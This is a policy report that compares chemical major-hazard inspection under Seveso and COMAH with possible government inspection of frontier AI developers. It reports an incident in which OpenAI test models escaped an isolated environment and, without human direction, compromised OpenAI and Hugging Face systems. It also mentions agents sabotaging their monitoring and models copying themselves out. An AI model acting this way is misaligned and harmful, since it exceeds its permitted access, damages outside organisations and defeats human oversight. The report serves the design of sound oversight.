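# Inspection of major-hazard sites as a model for government access to AI labs

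## Why hazardous sites are inspected, and why AI labs are compared with them

In major-hazard inspection, public authorities in Europe check chemical plants, refineries, fuel depots and other sites where an accident could kill people or poison land beyond the site boundary. The legal basis in the European Union is *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), usually called the Seveso III Directive, which covers over 11,000 industrial installations according to the European Commission (2025). In Great Britain it is *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), or COMAH. Both laws make the company that runs a site responsible for preventing accidents, and both require a public authority to check whether the company has met that responsibility.

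Some researchers and executives now want outsiders to have continuing access to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of their worry concerns systems that developers use internally, sometimes long before release and sometimes with no plan to release them. Because laws based on inspecting products cover such systems poorly, a law based on inspecting sites might work better. The chemical industry has operated under a law of this kind since the 1980s.

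### From Flixborough to COMAH

In March 1974 staff at the Nypro chemical works in Flixborough, England, found that one of a row of reactors had cracked and was leaking cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The company removed it and connected the reactors on either side with a bypass pipe so that production could continue. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, an accident summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that nobody made a drawing of the modification or pressure-tested the pipework after fitting it, and that only limited calculations were made of its strength. On Saturday 1 June the bypass ruptured and the escaping vapour exploded. The blast killed 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room, and would have killed more on a weekday, when the main office block was in use. Outside the site, 53 people reported injuries. Duffield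 (2003), in *Major Accident Prevention Policy in the European Union*, adds that a nearby steelworks lost its coolant, which could have set off another serious accident.

Two years later, on 10 July 1976, an uncontrolled reaction at the ICMESA plant in Meda, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, which drifted over the town of Seveso. Magenta (2026), in *Seveso, 50 years on*, lists faster production and poor management of procedures among the causes. Nobody died immediately, but the cloud held kilograms of dioxin, which can kill in microgram doses. By Duffield's account, the cloud contaminated about 25 square kilometres. More than 600 people had to leave their homes, and as many as 2,000 received treatment for dioxin poisoning.

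The accident at Flixborough came from a hurried change to the plant, and the one at Meda came from the way the company ran a reaction. Neither involved a defective product, so customers could not have noticed either problem from the goods.

*The Development of UK and European Major Hazards Legislation* recounts how an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards in Britain worked out the approach to control that later law followed. The European Community adopted the first Seveso Directive in 1982 and replaced it with Seveso II in 1996. Duffield describes the main changes. The first directive worked from a list of industrial installations, while Seveso II applied to any establishment that held enough of a dangerous substance. Seveso II also required operators to have a written accident prevention policy, because most of the major accidents that governments had reported to the Commission stemmed from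 bad management. Duffield counts the authorities' duty to organise a system of inspections among the new features. This European duty came some fourteen years after the first directive.

Britain implemented Seveso II through *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999*, leaving land-use planning to separate legislation. Seveso III followed in 2012, and COMAH 2015 replaced the 1999 regulations on 1 June 2015. The new regulations mostly revised the old ones. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* mentions an updated list of substances, wider duties to inform the public and more cooperation between neighbouring sites.

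### The operator proves, the authority checks

Four terms carry most of the weight, and the European and British texts define them in nearly the same words.

An *establishment* is the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present in at least the listed quantities, including its shared infrastructure. The *operator* is the person or company in control of it. A *major accident* is an event, such as a major emission, fire or explosion, that results from uncontrolled developments in running an establishment, involves at least one dangerous substance, and seriously endangers human health or the environment. The danger may be immediate or delayed, inside or outside the site. The *competent authority* is the public body, or group of bodies, with the legal duty to inspect and enforce.

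In Great Britain, the competent authority is HSE acting jointly with an environmental regulator. That regulator is the Environment Agency in England, the Scottish Environment Protection Agency in Scotland and Natural Resources Wales in Wales. At nuclear establishments, the Office for Nuclear Regulation takes HSE's place. HSE's *Introduction to Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH)* describes the joint management group through which the five organisations set common priorities. Joint regulation suits a law that aims to treat risks to the environment as seriously as risks to people.

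Regulation 5 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* contains the core of the system. Every operator must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and to reduce the harm to people and the environment if one happens. The operator must also demonstrate to the competent authority that it has done so, and must give the authority whatever help it needs to inspect, investigate and gather information. The European Union directive explicitly requires the operator to be able to prove its case "at any time". A plant's managers therefore need evidence that they have controlled the danger, even if the inspector has no evidence that the plant is dangerous.

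The duty to take "all measures necessary" covers limiting accidents as well as preventing them, so HSE concludes that the law allows for risks that operators cannot remove. HSE tests whether the operator has reduced risks to people as low as is reasonably practicable, and applies a higher standard to greater hazards. Operators of the largest sites demonstrate this in a document called a safety report.

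The state's competent authority must inspect sites, and must prohibit operation where an operator's safety measures are seriously deficient. The legal definition of inspection covers site visits, checks of internal measures, systems and reports, and any follow-up. Inspections are meant to promote compliance as well as to check it. The operator remains responsible, because the directive sets up competent authorities "without prejudice to the operator's responsibilities". A company therefore cannot defend itself after an explosion by saying that the inspector had found nothing wrong.

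### Regulating a site and regulating a product

Most safety law that consumers meet is product law, which imposes duties when a product such as a car, toy or drug reaches the market. Seveso and COMAH instead regulate a site and the activities there, whether or not any product ever leaves it.

The difference shows in the definition of a dangerous substance, which includes raw materials, by-products, residues and intermediates (substances a plant makes on the way to making something else). It also includes substances that could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control. Past accidents explain why the definition is so broad. The dioxin at Meda was an unwanted by-product. At Bhopal in India, where a Union Carbide plant killed more than 2,500 people in 1984, the gas came from 40 tonnes of an intermediate, and Duffield remarks that storing it in bulk was convenient but not essential. In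 Toulouse in 2001, a warehouse holding off-specification material awaiting reprocessing blew up and killed 30 people, eight of them outside the site. A regulator who tested only the pesticides and fertilisers these companies sold would have learned very little about these hazards.

Major-hazard rules also apply earlier than product law. The operator of a new establishment must notify the authority before construction starts and again before operation, and must give advance notice of any significant change in its substances or processes. Product law has no obvious basis for such requirements, because there is nothing to sell at that stage.

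AI law has developed mainly as product regulation. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, studied American and European rules for frontier AI and found three assumptions taken from product regulation: that a company first develops a system and then deploys it, that the risk comes from outside use, and that obligations begin at market entry. These assumptions fit present practice poorly. Some newer laws mention internal use, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) still calls the application of the European Union's AI Act to such use an open question.

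### How harm could start inside an AI developer

Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is past the experimental stage and does real work for the company's own staff.

An AI model can be more hazardous inside the company than after release. Public versions are trained to refuse harmful requests and have content filters and usage limits. Inside the company, staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let a model do things that no customer can have it do, which are to read and change the company's code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions can change the model's instructions and so make it cause harm, deliberately or by accident.

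Research agents, AI systems that carry out AI research or engineering with little human direction, make the potential consequences of AI development more serious. They write code, run experiments and use the results to plan more. Kwon and Casper report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set a goal of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

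An internal AI system could cause harm before release in at least two ways. It could act directly on the company's computers or on other people's, or it could write a flaw into its successors or the safeguards around them. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* points out that companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and to analyse the results of safety tests. Based on a review of public materials, it raises the concern that much of this work goes unmonitored. Kwon and Casper argue more broadly that internal use should concern the public because it feeds into everything a company sells, and nobody outside the company can see the choices it involves.

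The direct kind of harm has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) outlines what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models got out and, without human direction, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use and did not intend to release. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

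The order in which people found out matters as much as the intrusion. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the misbehaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognise its significance, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI, which called the episode a "warning shot", published a technical report on 26 August, and two independent research firms published findings the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

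The episode partly fits the Seveso definition of a major accident, because uncontrolled developments in the course of an operation had consequences outside the organisation responsible. But it involved no dangerous substance and no serious danger to health or the environment. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that equally misaligned agents with greater capabilities could do catastrophic damage, and adds that similar but milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. A chemical engineer would probably class the episode as a near miss. It shows that a model that was not on sale was able to damage an outside company, but not that an inspector would have prevented this. An inspector who visited in June and asked to see internal incident reports might have made connections the staff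 had missed, or might have been shown an orderly sandbox and left without finding a problem.

### Who has compared AI labs with hazardous industries

The closest existing link between AI and COMAH is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend safety cases to AI developers and regulators, and briefly cite British petrochemical installations among the industries that already use them. They write that regulators in these industries must approve the safety case before granting a licence to build or operate, which is a little imprecise for hazardous sites. Under the European Union directive, the authority examines the operator's safety report, tells the operator its conclusions, and may prohibit the site from starting or continuing. This gives the authority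 a power to stop a site rather than a duty to approve it, a difference that matters to anyone who wants to copy the system.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who write from a safety engineering background in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are less impressed with how AI safety cases have borrowed from other industries so far. They argue that in aerospace, nuclear power or chemicals, a safety case follows a system from its first design to its decommissioning, while the AI versions mostly try to show, once a model exists, that tests have found nothing bad enough to stop its deployment. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes fail to crash. Another of their arguments applies to inspection as much as to safety cases. A method's success in dangerous industries is a reason to adopt it only if the parts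 that made it work are adopted along with the name.

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons have attracted far more attention as comparisons for AI than chemical plants have. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many concern the early history of the bomb, rivalry between states, or international bodies and treaties. The works relevant to inspection are a smaller, newer group on domestic safety regulation. They use bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as models, and several propose a single outside overseer with a clear mandate. The lessons Hatz draws from this group include the need for technical expertise within the regulator and for monitoring during development and testing as well as deployment. Kwon and Casper also use the nuclear precedent,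 contrasting the secrecy of internal AI use with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to AI companies, and compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Critics of the nuclear analogy can point to many differences. AI is software and hard to detect, it has uses across the whole economy, it changes quickly, private companies dominate it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, since we learn something by finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of making comparisons, but it does not support any particular rule, which still has to be justified for AI.

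None of these works breaks the Seveso and COMAH inspection system into its parts and examines what each would need to function inside an AI developer. This report makes that comparison. HSE, the European Commission and the works above have not proposed it, so it needs its own justification.

AI labs are compared with hazardous sites partly because this avoids some of the objections to the nuclear analogy. Nuclear technology began under state control, whereas the Seveso directive regulates industries full of private companies with trade secrets and competitors. The directive also covers sites as technically different as refineries, fireworks stores and chemical warehouses. It can do so because it is, in Duffield's phrase, "goal orientated", meaning that it sets the result and leaves the operator to choose and justify the means. For a technology whose methods change every few months, that seems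 a better starting point than a rulebook for one type of reactor.

The objection that AI is software remains serious. An inspector can measure the chlorine in a tank and expect it to be there tomorrow, whereas a model is a file that staff can copy or modify in an afternoon. Seveso's basic unit is the establishment, a location with a boundary, and its rules on accidents that spread from one site to another cover sites that are close together. An accident at an AI developer could spread to any organisation with an internet connection, as when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face over a network.

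## Which sites are covered and what operators must demonstrate

The Seveso rules apply to a site based on which dangerous substances it holds and in what quantities. Annex I of the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) sets two thresholds for most substances. A site that reaches the lower threshold is a lower-tier establishment, and one that reaches the higher threshold is an upper-tier establishment, whose operator must demonstrate more. Some thresholds apply to a named chemical and others to a category of hazard, so a new poison is not exempt just because the annex doesn't name it.

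| Substance or category | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Liquefied flammable gases | 50 | 200 |
| Acute toxic, category 2 | 50 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Methyl isocyanate | – | 0.15 |
| Dioxins | – | 0.001 |

Methyl isocyanate is the gas that escaped at Bhopal. The 40 tonnes there were more than 250 times the present threshold.

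### The addition rule

An operator cannot stay in the lower tier by holding moderate amounts of several similar substances. Where no single substance reaches its upper-tier threshold, the operator divides the amount of each by its threshold and adds up the fractions. The site is upper tier if

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + ... ≥ 1

where q is the amount of a substance on the site and Q is its upper-tier threshold. Suppose a site has 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of a category 2 acute toxic. The chlorine contributes 15/25, or 0.6, and the other substance 100/200, or 0.5. The total is 1.1, so the site is upper tier, although either substance alone would have left it in the lower tier. The same sum with lower-tier thresholds decides whether a smaller site comes under the law at all. Five tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of the other substance give 0.5 + 0.6, which is enough.

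The operator calculates the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the site is in the upper tier if any of the three totals reaches 1. For example, a site might have 120 tonnes of a liquid whose only hazard is category 2 toxicity, and 120 tonnes of liquefied flammable gas. Each contributes 0.6, but to different sums, so the site stays in the lower tier.

The threshold for a substance applies to the largest amount likely to be present at any one time, not to the yearly average. An operator may ignore a substance held at 2 per cent or less of its threshold if, where it is kept, it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. Substances outside the EU's chemical classification law, including waste, are provisionally placed in the most similar category if they could cause a comparable accident.

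### From notification to safety report

Every operator must send the authority a notification. It names the operator and the person in charge, lists the dangerous substances with their quantities and physical form, and describes the site's activity and surroundings, including any neighbours that could cause an accident or make one worse. The authority therefore knows that a site exists, and roughly why it is dangerous, before an inspector visits.

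Every operator must also write a major-accident prevention policy that sets out its aims, its managers' responsibilities and its commitment to keep improving. HSE expects a short, simple document that refers to the safety management system, which consists of the procedures, training records and audits the company uses to carry out the policy. The system must cover management of change, the procedure for planning modifications such as the bypass at Flixborough.

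Only upper-tier operators write a safety report. The European Union requires it to contain, among other things:

- a description of the site, its surroundings and its processes, with an inventory of dangerous substances
- the possible major-accident scenarios, with their probability or the conditions in which they could occur, and the events that could trigger them
- an assessment of how far and how badly each accident could spread, with maps or an equivalent
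- a review of past accidents with the same substances and processes, and the specific measures taken in response
- the equipment and organisation for limiting the damage.

The report must also name the organisations that helped write it and show that the operator considered safety in designing, building, operating and maintaining the plant. Upper-tier operators also prepare an emergency plan for the site and give public authorities the information they need to plan for emergencies outside it.

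The operator must review the safety report at least every five years, and HSE wants to be told about the review even if the report doesn't change. A major accident at the site, or any modification that could significantly affect the hazards, requires an earlier review. The authority can also ask for one when new facts or technical knowledge justify it, including lessons from near misses.

### Assessing the report and checking the site

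The British authority publishes the criteria its assessors use. HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides* has separate sets for subjects such as accident prediction, mechanical engineering, human factors and emergency response. HSE's *Technical Assessment Criteria* includes some very general tests. A report should show a clear link between the operator's measures and the hazards it describes, and should demonstrate how those measures will prevent foreseeable failures. HSE's more detailed *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)* is based on its authors' professional judgement and carries a warning that parts of it are out of date, so even a mature regulator has trouble keeping detailed criteria current.

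Ireland implements the same directive, and the Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) explains how an assessor uses criteria to reach a verdict. Each criterion has one, two or three stars. Failing to meet a one-star criterion, such as giving the maximum quantity of every dangerous substance, is an omission. Failing to meet a two-star criterion, such as taking human factors into account, could be a significant omission. Failing to meet a three-star criterion, such as identifying all potential major accidents, could be a serious deficiency. The authority gives its conclusions within four months. If something is missing, the operator has one chance to supply it, normally within a month, and the authority then has two months to accept or reject the report. After a rejection, the operator must submit a new report, which restarts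 the process.

Under Britain's *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the operator of a new upper-tier site may not start construction or operation until it has the authority's conclusions. In Ireland, the Health and Safety Authority must also reach a positive conclusion and give permission, which is close to a licence.

An assessor can accept a safety report that describes a relief valve without knowing whether the valve works. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* therefore require British inspectors to check that the report "adequately reflects the conditions in the establishment". Under the same regulation, inspections must not depend on the operator having submitted a report. Otherwise the authority could not inspect lower-tier sites, whose operators do not write these reports, and an upper-tier operator could delay a visit by submitting its report late.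 Even an honest report goes out of date. One written at Flixborough in January 1974 would no longer have matched the plant by May.

### What could replace tonnes

For AI, California and the European Union both base their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the thresholds. California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have heavier duties, so SB 53 has two tiers, as Seveso does. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in most respects. In the EU's AI Act, the safety requirements start at 10^25 operations for models deployed in the EU. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose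 model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, which could exclude the research agents that worry people most.

Like tonnage, compute is useful partly because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do, but it is a much worse guide to danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training. Models of this kind improve when they have more time to think about each question, and a limit on training compute does not account for that.

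Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used for generating artificial training data or for failed training runs. If a model goes on learning after release, does all its later use count as training? If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a powerful successor below the threshold, should the law cover the successor? Lawmakers could answer each question, but states might answer them differently, and developers would have reason to keep their models just under the threshold.

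Chemical companies and AI developers both have an incentive to stay below regulatory thresholds. An operator that cuts its chlorine from 30 tonnes to 20 to leave the upper tier makes its neighbours safer, but a developer that gets under a compute threshold by switching to a more efficient training method may not make anyone safer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model, and a threshold applied to each model separately misses this. A regulator could use an addition rule, expressing each model's compute as a fraction of the threshold and adding the fractions, but the sum would not mean much. Adding the fractions for chlorine and another poison makes sense because each threshold roughly reflects how dangerous a tonne of that substance is. No comparable research shows that ten models trained with 10^25 operations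 are as dangerous as one trained with 10^26.

A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies, but a well-funded laboratory that kept its best models for its own research could be very dangerous and earn little. Research and development spending is a better measure for internal systems, because a company has to pay for them whether or not it sells them.

Regulators ultimately want to know about a model's capabilities, and some developers already use capability levels to decide which safeguards a model needs. But using capability to decide whether the law applies has a serious flaw, because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, or not to disclose them. Experts also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and some may emerge during training, when measurement is hardest. Annex I's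 treatment of unclassified substances suggests a partial remedy. A regulator could provisionally treat any untested model as being as dangerous as the most similar tested model, so that developers would gain no advantage from not testing.

Internal agent use would be the most direct measure of the hazard inside a lab, but none of the laws Kodama and Chen describe uses it as a threshold. A regulator could count the compute that a company's research agents use at their busiest, just as Annex I counts the largest quantity likely to be on site. Counting agents would be less useful, since one agent can start many others. But compute wouldn't measure what the agents are permitted to do, and a thousand agents that can only read papers are probably less dangerous than one that can alter the company's monitoring software.

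Research spending could first determine which companies must notify the authority, since it is simple and hard to hide. Internal agent use, those agents' permissions and tested capabilities could then determine which companies must write a full safety report. A chemical site's tier also influences how often inspectors visit, so if AI regulation worked the same way, a company placed in the wrong tier could be inspected too often or too rarely.

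### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to companies rather than to models or their uses. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to update such a threshold less often than one based on compute.

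Their better argument is that a regulator that examined each model separately could miss dangers that do not belong to any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a highly capable agent has no secret information about biological weapons, but a weaker model in the same company does. A misaligned model might also help to build or monitor later ones.

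They compare AI companies to banks, which the law supervises because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drug law, by contrast, can concentrate on the product because a drug is unlikely to become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Chemical plants are like banks in this respect, since the safety of a tank of cyclohexane depends on how well people maintain the pipes.

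Regulating companies also avoids the need to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine the ones they have. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports it would have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk, whatever the company called it. Seveso operators must likewise carry out periodic reviews and give advance notice of significant changes, though for AI the notices would matter far more than a five-year review.

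A company could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that this would be conspicuous. This seems right. A more worrying objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law for large developers would then be insufficient, though still necessary, and admit that they have no very good answer for smaller developers. They mention heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which is sensible but would not regulate those developers.

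Seveso's thresholds apply to each establishment separately, so a firm with five plants may have two in the upper tier and three outside the law. This would work badly for AI, because a developer may train a model in one rented data centre, run it in others and supervise it from an office with no specialised hardware. The directive's definition of an operator is more useful, because it lets countries include whoever holds decisive power over a site's technical functioning. An AI law could place the duty on the company that controls the models, wherever the computers are and whoever owns them. SB 53 already does something like this, since one sufficiently large model brings the developer under the law and many of the duties then concern how the developer runs itself.

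### What a developer would submit

The closest thing in AI law to a prevention policy is the "frontier AI framework" that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. According to Kodama and Chen, it must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and protects model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The developer must follow it or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A chemical operator's policy matters less legally, because the operator must take all measures necessary regardless of what it wrote in the policy. Under SB 53, much of a developer's duty is to keep its own promises, which gives it an incentive to make modest ones.

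Risk reports are closer to safety reports because they discuss particular models and their safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of these reports. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This is much more frequent than Seveso's five years, but a summary gives officials the company's conclusions and may reveal little about how it reached them.

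In a real equivalent of the safety report, a company would first list its powerful models, including unreleased and "helpful-only" versions, and what its agents have permission to do. It would work through accident scenarios step by step, such as an agent leaving a test environment, and identify the outside organisations that could be harmed. It would also review earlier incidents, both its own and other developers'. After July 2026, any developer testing its models' hacking skills would have to explain why they could not do to another organisation what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face.

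AI researchers usually call the argument in such a document a safety case. Feakins and colleagues, who argue that AI safety cases begin too late, also criticise how researchers construct them. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Another proposal would turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, although regulators adopted the method partly to avoid them. Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing a safety case into separate parts, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

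Defining a hazard is also difficult. One influential framework covers only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm. A safety engineer would first record the faulty goal as a hazard, then estimate its possible consequences. Chemical practice is clearly better here, because Seveso operators must have a system for reporting and investigating near misses. A developer that looked only for catastrophes might have ignored the misbehaviour that an OpenAI team noticed in May.

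Engineers call a safety case that merely confirms what its author wanted to believe "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related criticism. He argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. They sketch one covering deceptive models and weapons capabilities, with separate arguments for development, deployment and the period afterwards. The sketch illustrates a better document, but it is not evidence that writing one would have led a developer to find a danger it had missed. To establish that, an inspector would have to compare the document with the lab.

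Their criticism applies especially to internal use. A safety case finished just before release comes too late if the model has already spent months writing the company's code. A developer that had to submit its report before starting a large training run, as chemical operators do before construction, could not yet describe the model's capabilities, but it could describe the scenarios it was preparing for, the limits on the model's access and the results that would make it stop. It could then add test results before giving the model to its own staff.

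### "All measures necessary" without a standard

For risks to people, HSE judges "all measures necessary" by its "as low as reasonably practicable" test. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains this test. The operator must at least follow recognised good practice. Unless the remaining risk is very low, it must then answer two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" It may reject a reasonable measure only if it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

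In 2008, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million. It also discussed the factor by which a measure's cost might have to exceed its benefit before an operator could refuse it, from 1 to a suggested maximum of 10. At a factor of 10, an operator would have to spend up to £16.5 million on a measure expected to save one life. The factor rises with the risk, but HSE admitted that it was unclear how quickly. Above a certain level, the risk is intolerable and the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* accepts that a measure required at a new plant may not be reasonably practicable at an old one.

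This depends on good practice, which AI lacks. Feakins and colleagues write that engineers in other industries derive safety requirements from established standards, which frontier AI currently lacks. They hope standards will develop, perhaps by tying developers' own capability levels to industry-wide requirements, as carmakers have done with their safety levels. Until then, an inspector who finds that a lab monitors half of its research agents has no agreed figure to compare that with.

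The arithmetic of the "reasonably practicable" test also fails for extinction risk. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the risk seems infinite. They suggest that the test eases this problem, but it is hard to see how. If the possible loss is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability, and the test would forbid the model. If a developer instead chooses a finite loss and a tiny probability, the test may permit almost anything. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because thousands of valves have failed, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents that sabotage their own monitoring.

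The two questions are still of some use. A developer can list further precautions, such as recording everything its agents do, withdrawing permissions they rarely need or slowing a training run to allow more tests, and explain why it has not adopted them. An inspector with access to several labs could ask one company why it had rejected a precaution that its competitors found affordable. Good practice could develop from such comparisons. The EU's Code of Practice, which several leading developers have signed, provides some starting points. Kodama and Chen report that signatories must protect their models against insider threats, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release.

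In an AI law, "all measures necessary" would therefore mean, at first, that a developer must look for further precautions and justify rejecting them. That duty is weaker than the one the phrase imposes at a chlorine plant, but stronger than a promise to follow one's own policy. It would not give an inspector a way to judge when a risk is too great to accept at all. HSE has published a limit on the risk to individual workers and neighbours. A legislature would have to set one for AI, because comparing the labs would show only which was the most careful.

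## How visits are scheduled and how often they happen

Under Article 20 of the European Union directive, inspectors must normally visit an upper-tier site at least once a year and a lower-tier site at least once every three years. A national authority may set different intervals if it has ranked its sites by risk, and Britain bases its whole system on that exception.

### The timetable in Article 20

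Every establishment must come under an inspection plan, which a country may draw up at national, regional or local level. The plan lists the sites in its area and assesses the safety issues there. It also identifies groups of sites where one accident could cause another, and sites where an outside hazard, such as river flooding, could start an accident or make one worse. It sets out how the authority will carry out routine and non-routine inspections, and how different inspection authorities will cooperate.

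The authority uses the plan to prepare programmes of routine inspections, which state how often inspectors visit each type of site. The limits of one and three years apply to the time between site visits, so an authority cannot meet them by reading documents in its office.

An inspection has to allow a "planned and systematic examination" of the site's technical, organisational and managerial systems, so training records fall within its scope as much as valves do.

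The one-year and three-year limits do not apply if the authority bases its programme on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. The appraisal must consider at least the harm each site could do to people and the environment, and the site's record of complying with the directive. Where appropriate, the authority also considers inspectors' findings under other European laws. Article 20 sets no maximum gap between visits for an authority that uses this exception. The European Commission holds that the appraisal must be at least as effective as yearly or three-yearly visits, but the article gives no way to measure that.

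Some inspections fall outside the programme. The authority must investigate serious complaints, serious accidents, near misses, incidents and cases of non-compliance "as soon as possible", which leaves the exact timing to its judgement.

After any inspection, the authority has four months to send the operator its conclusions and the actions it requires, and must ensure that the operator completes those actions within a reasonable time. If the inspectors found an important case of non-compliance, they must inspect again within six months. An operator with a serious fault could therefore wait four months for the written conclusions and have only two more to fix the fault before the inspectors return.

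### How Britain ranks its sites

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* made the exception mandatory in Britain by requiring the competent authority to prepare a systematic appraisal. They set no maximum gap between visits for either tier, so the law does not guarantee a yearly visit even to upper-tier sites.

According to HSE's *Understanding COMAH* framework on performance, the authority first gives each site two hazard ratings from A to D, one for the danger to people and one for the danger to the environment. The ratings depend on the substances, the processes, the number of people on the site and nearby, and the sensitivity of the surroundings, all of which change little from year to year. Sites in band A get at least one inspection a year, while those in other bands may wait longer.

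The operator's record then affects how often inspectors visit and how thoroughly they inspect. Past enforcement counts most, followed by failures to carry out actions that inspectors required. A recent order to stop an activity leads to closer inspection the following year.

A good record has the opposite effect. An operator can also offer the results of outside audits or its membership of a trade association's safety scheme. HSE asks about the auditors' qualifications, expects to see the full report, including any faults found, and prefers audits no more than three years apart. This evidence is unlikely to remove a priority from the plan, but it can narrow what inspectors examine and may let them spend less time on paperwork and more on the plant itself. Hazard remains the main factor, so inspectors will still visit a well-run refinery often if it is next to a town.

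The authority also chooses priority topics, which inspectors examine in depth at many sites. In 2015 the topics included ageing plant and emergency planning. For each topic, the authority publishes a guide that explains why it was chosen, what standard the law requires and how inspectors will score the operator. Climate change is a newer topic. SEPA's *Delivery guide natech climate change adaptation* tells inspection teams to identify the main ways natural hazards could cause an accident at each site, so that they can direct later visits to the worst cases. According to Nicholas's presentation *Climate change adaptation*, the environmental regulators planned to spend about two years gathering evidence and advising operators before starting their first interventions in 2025/26.

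### What the operator knows in advance

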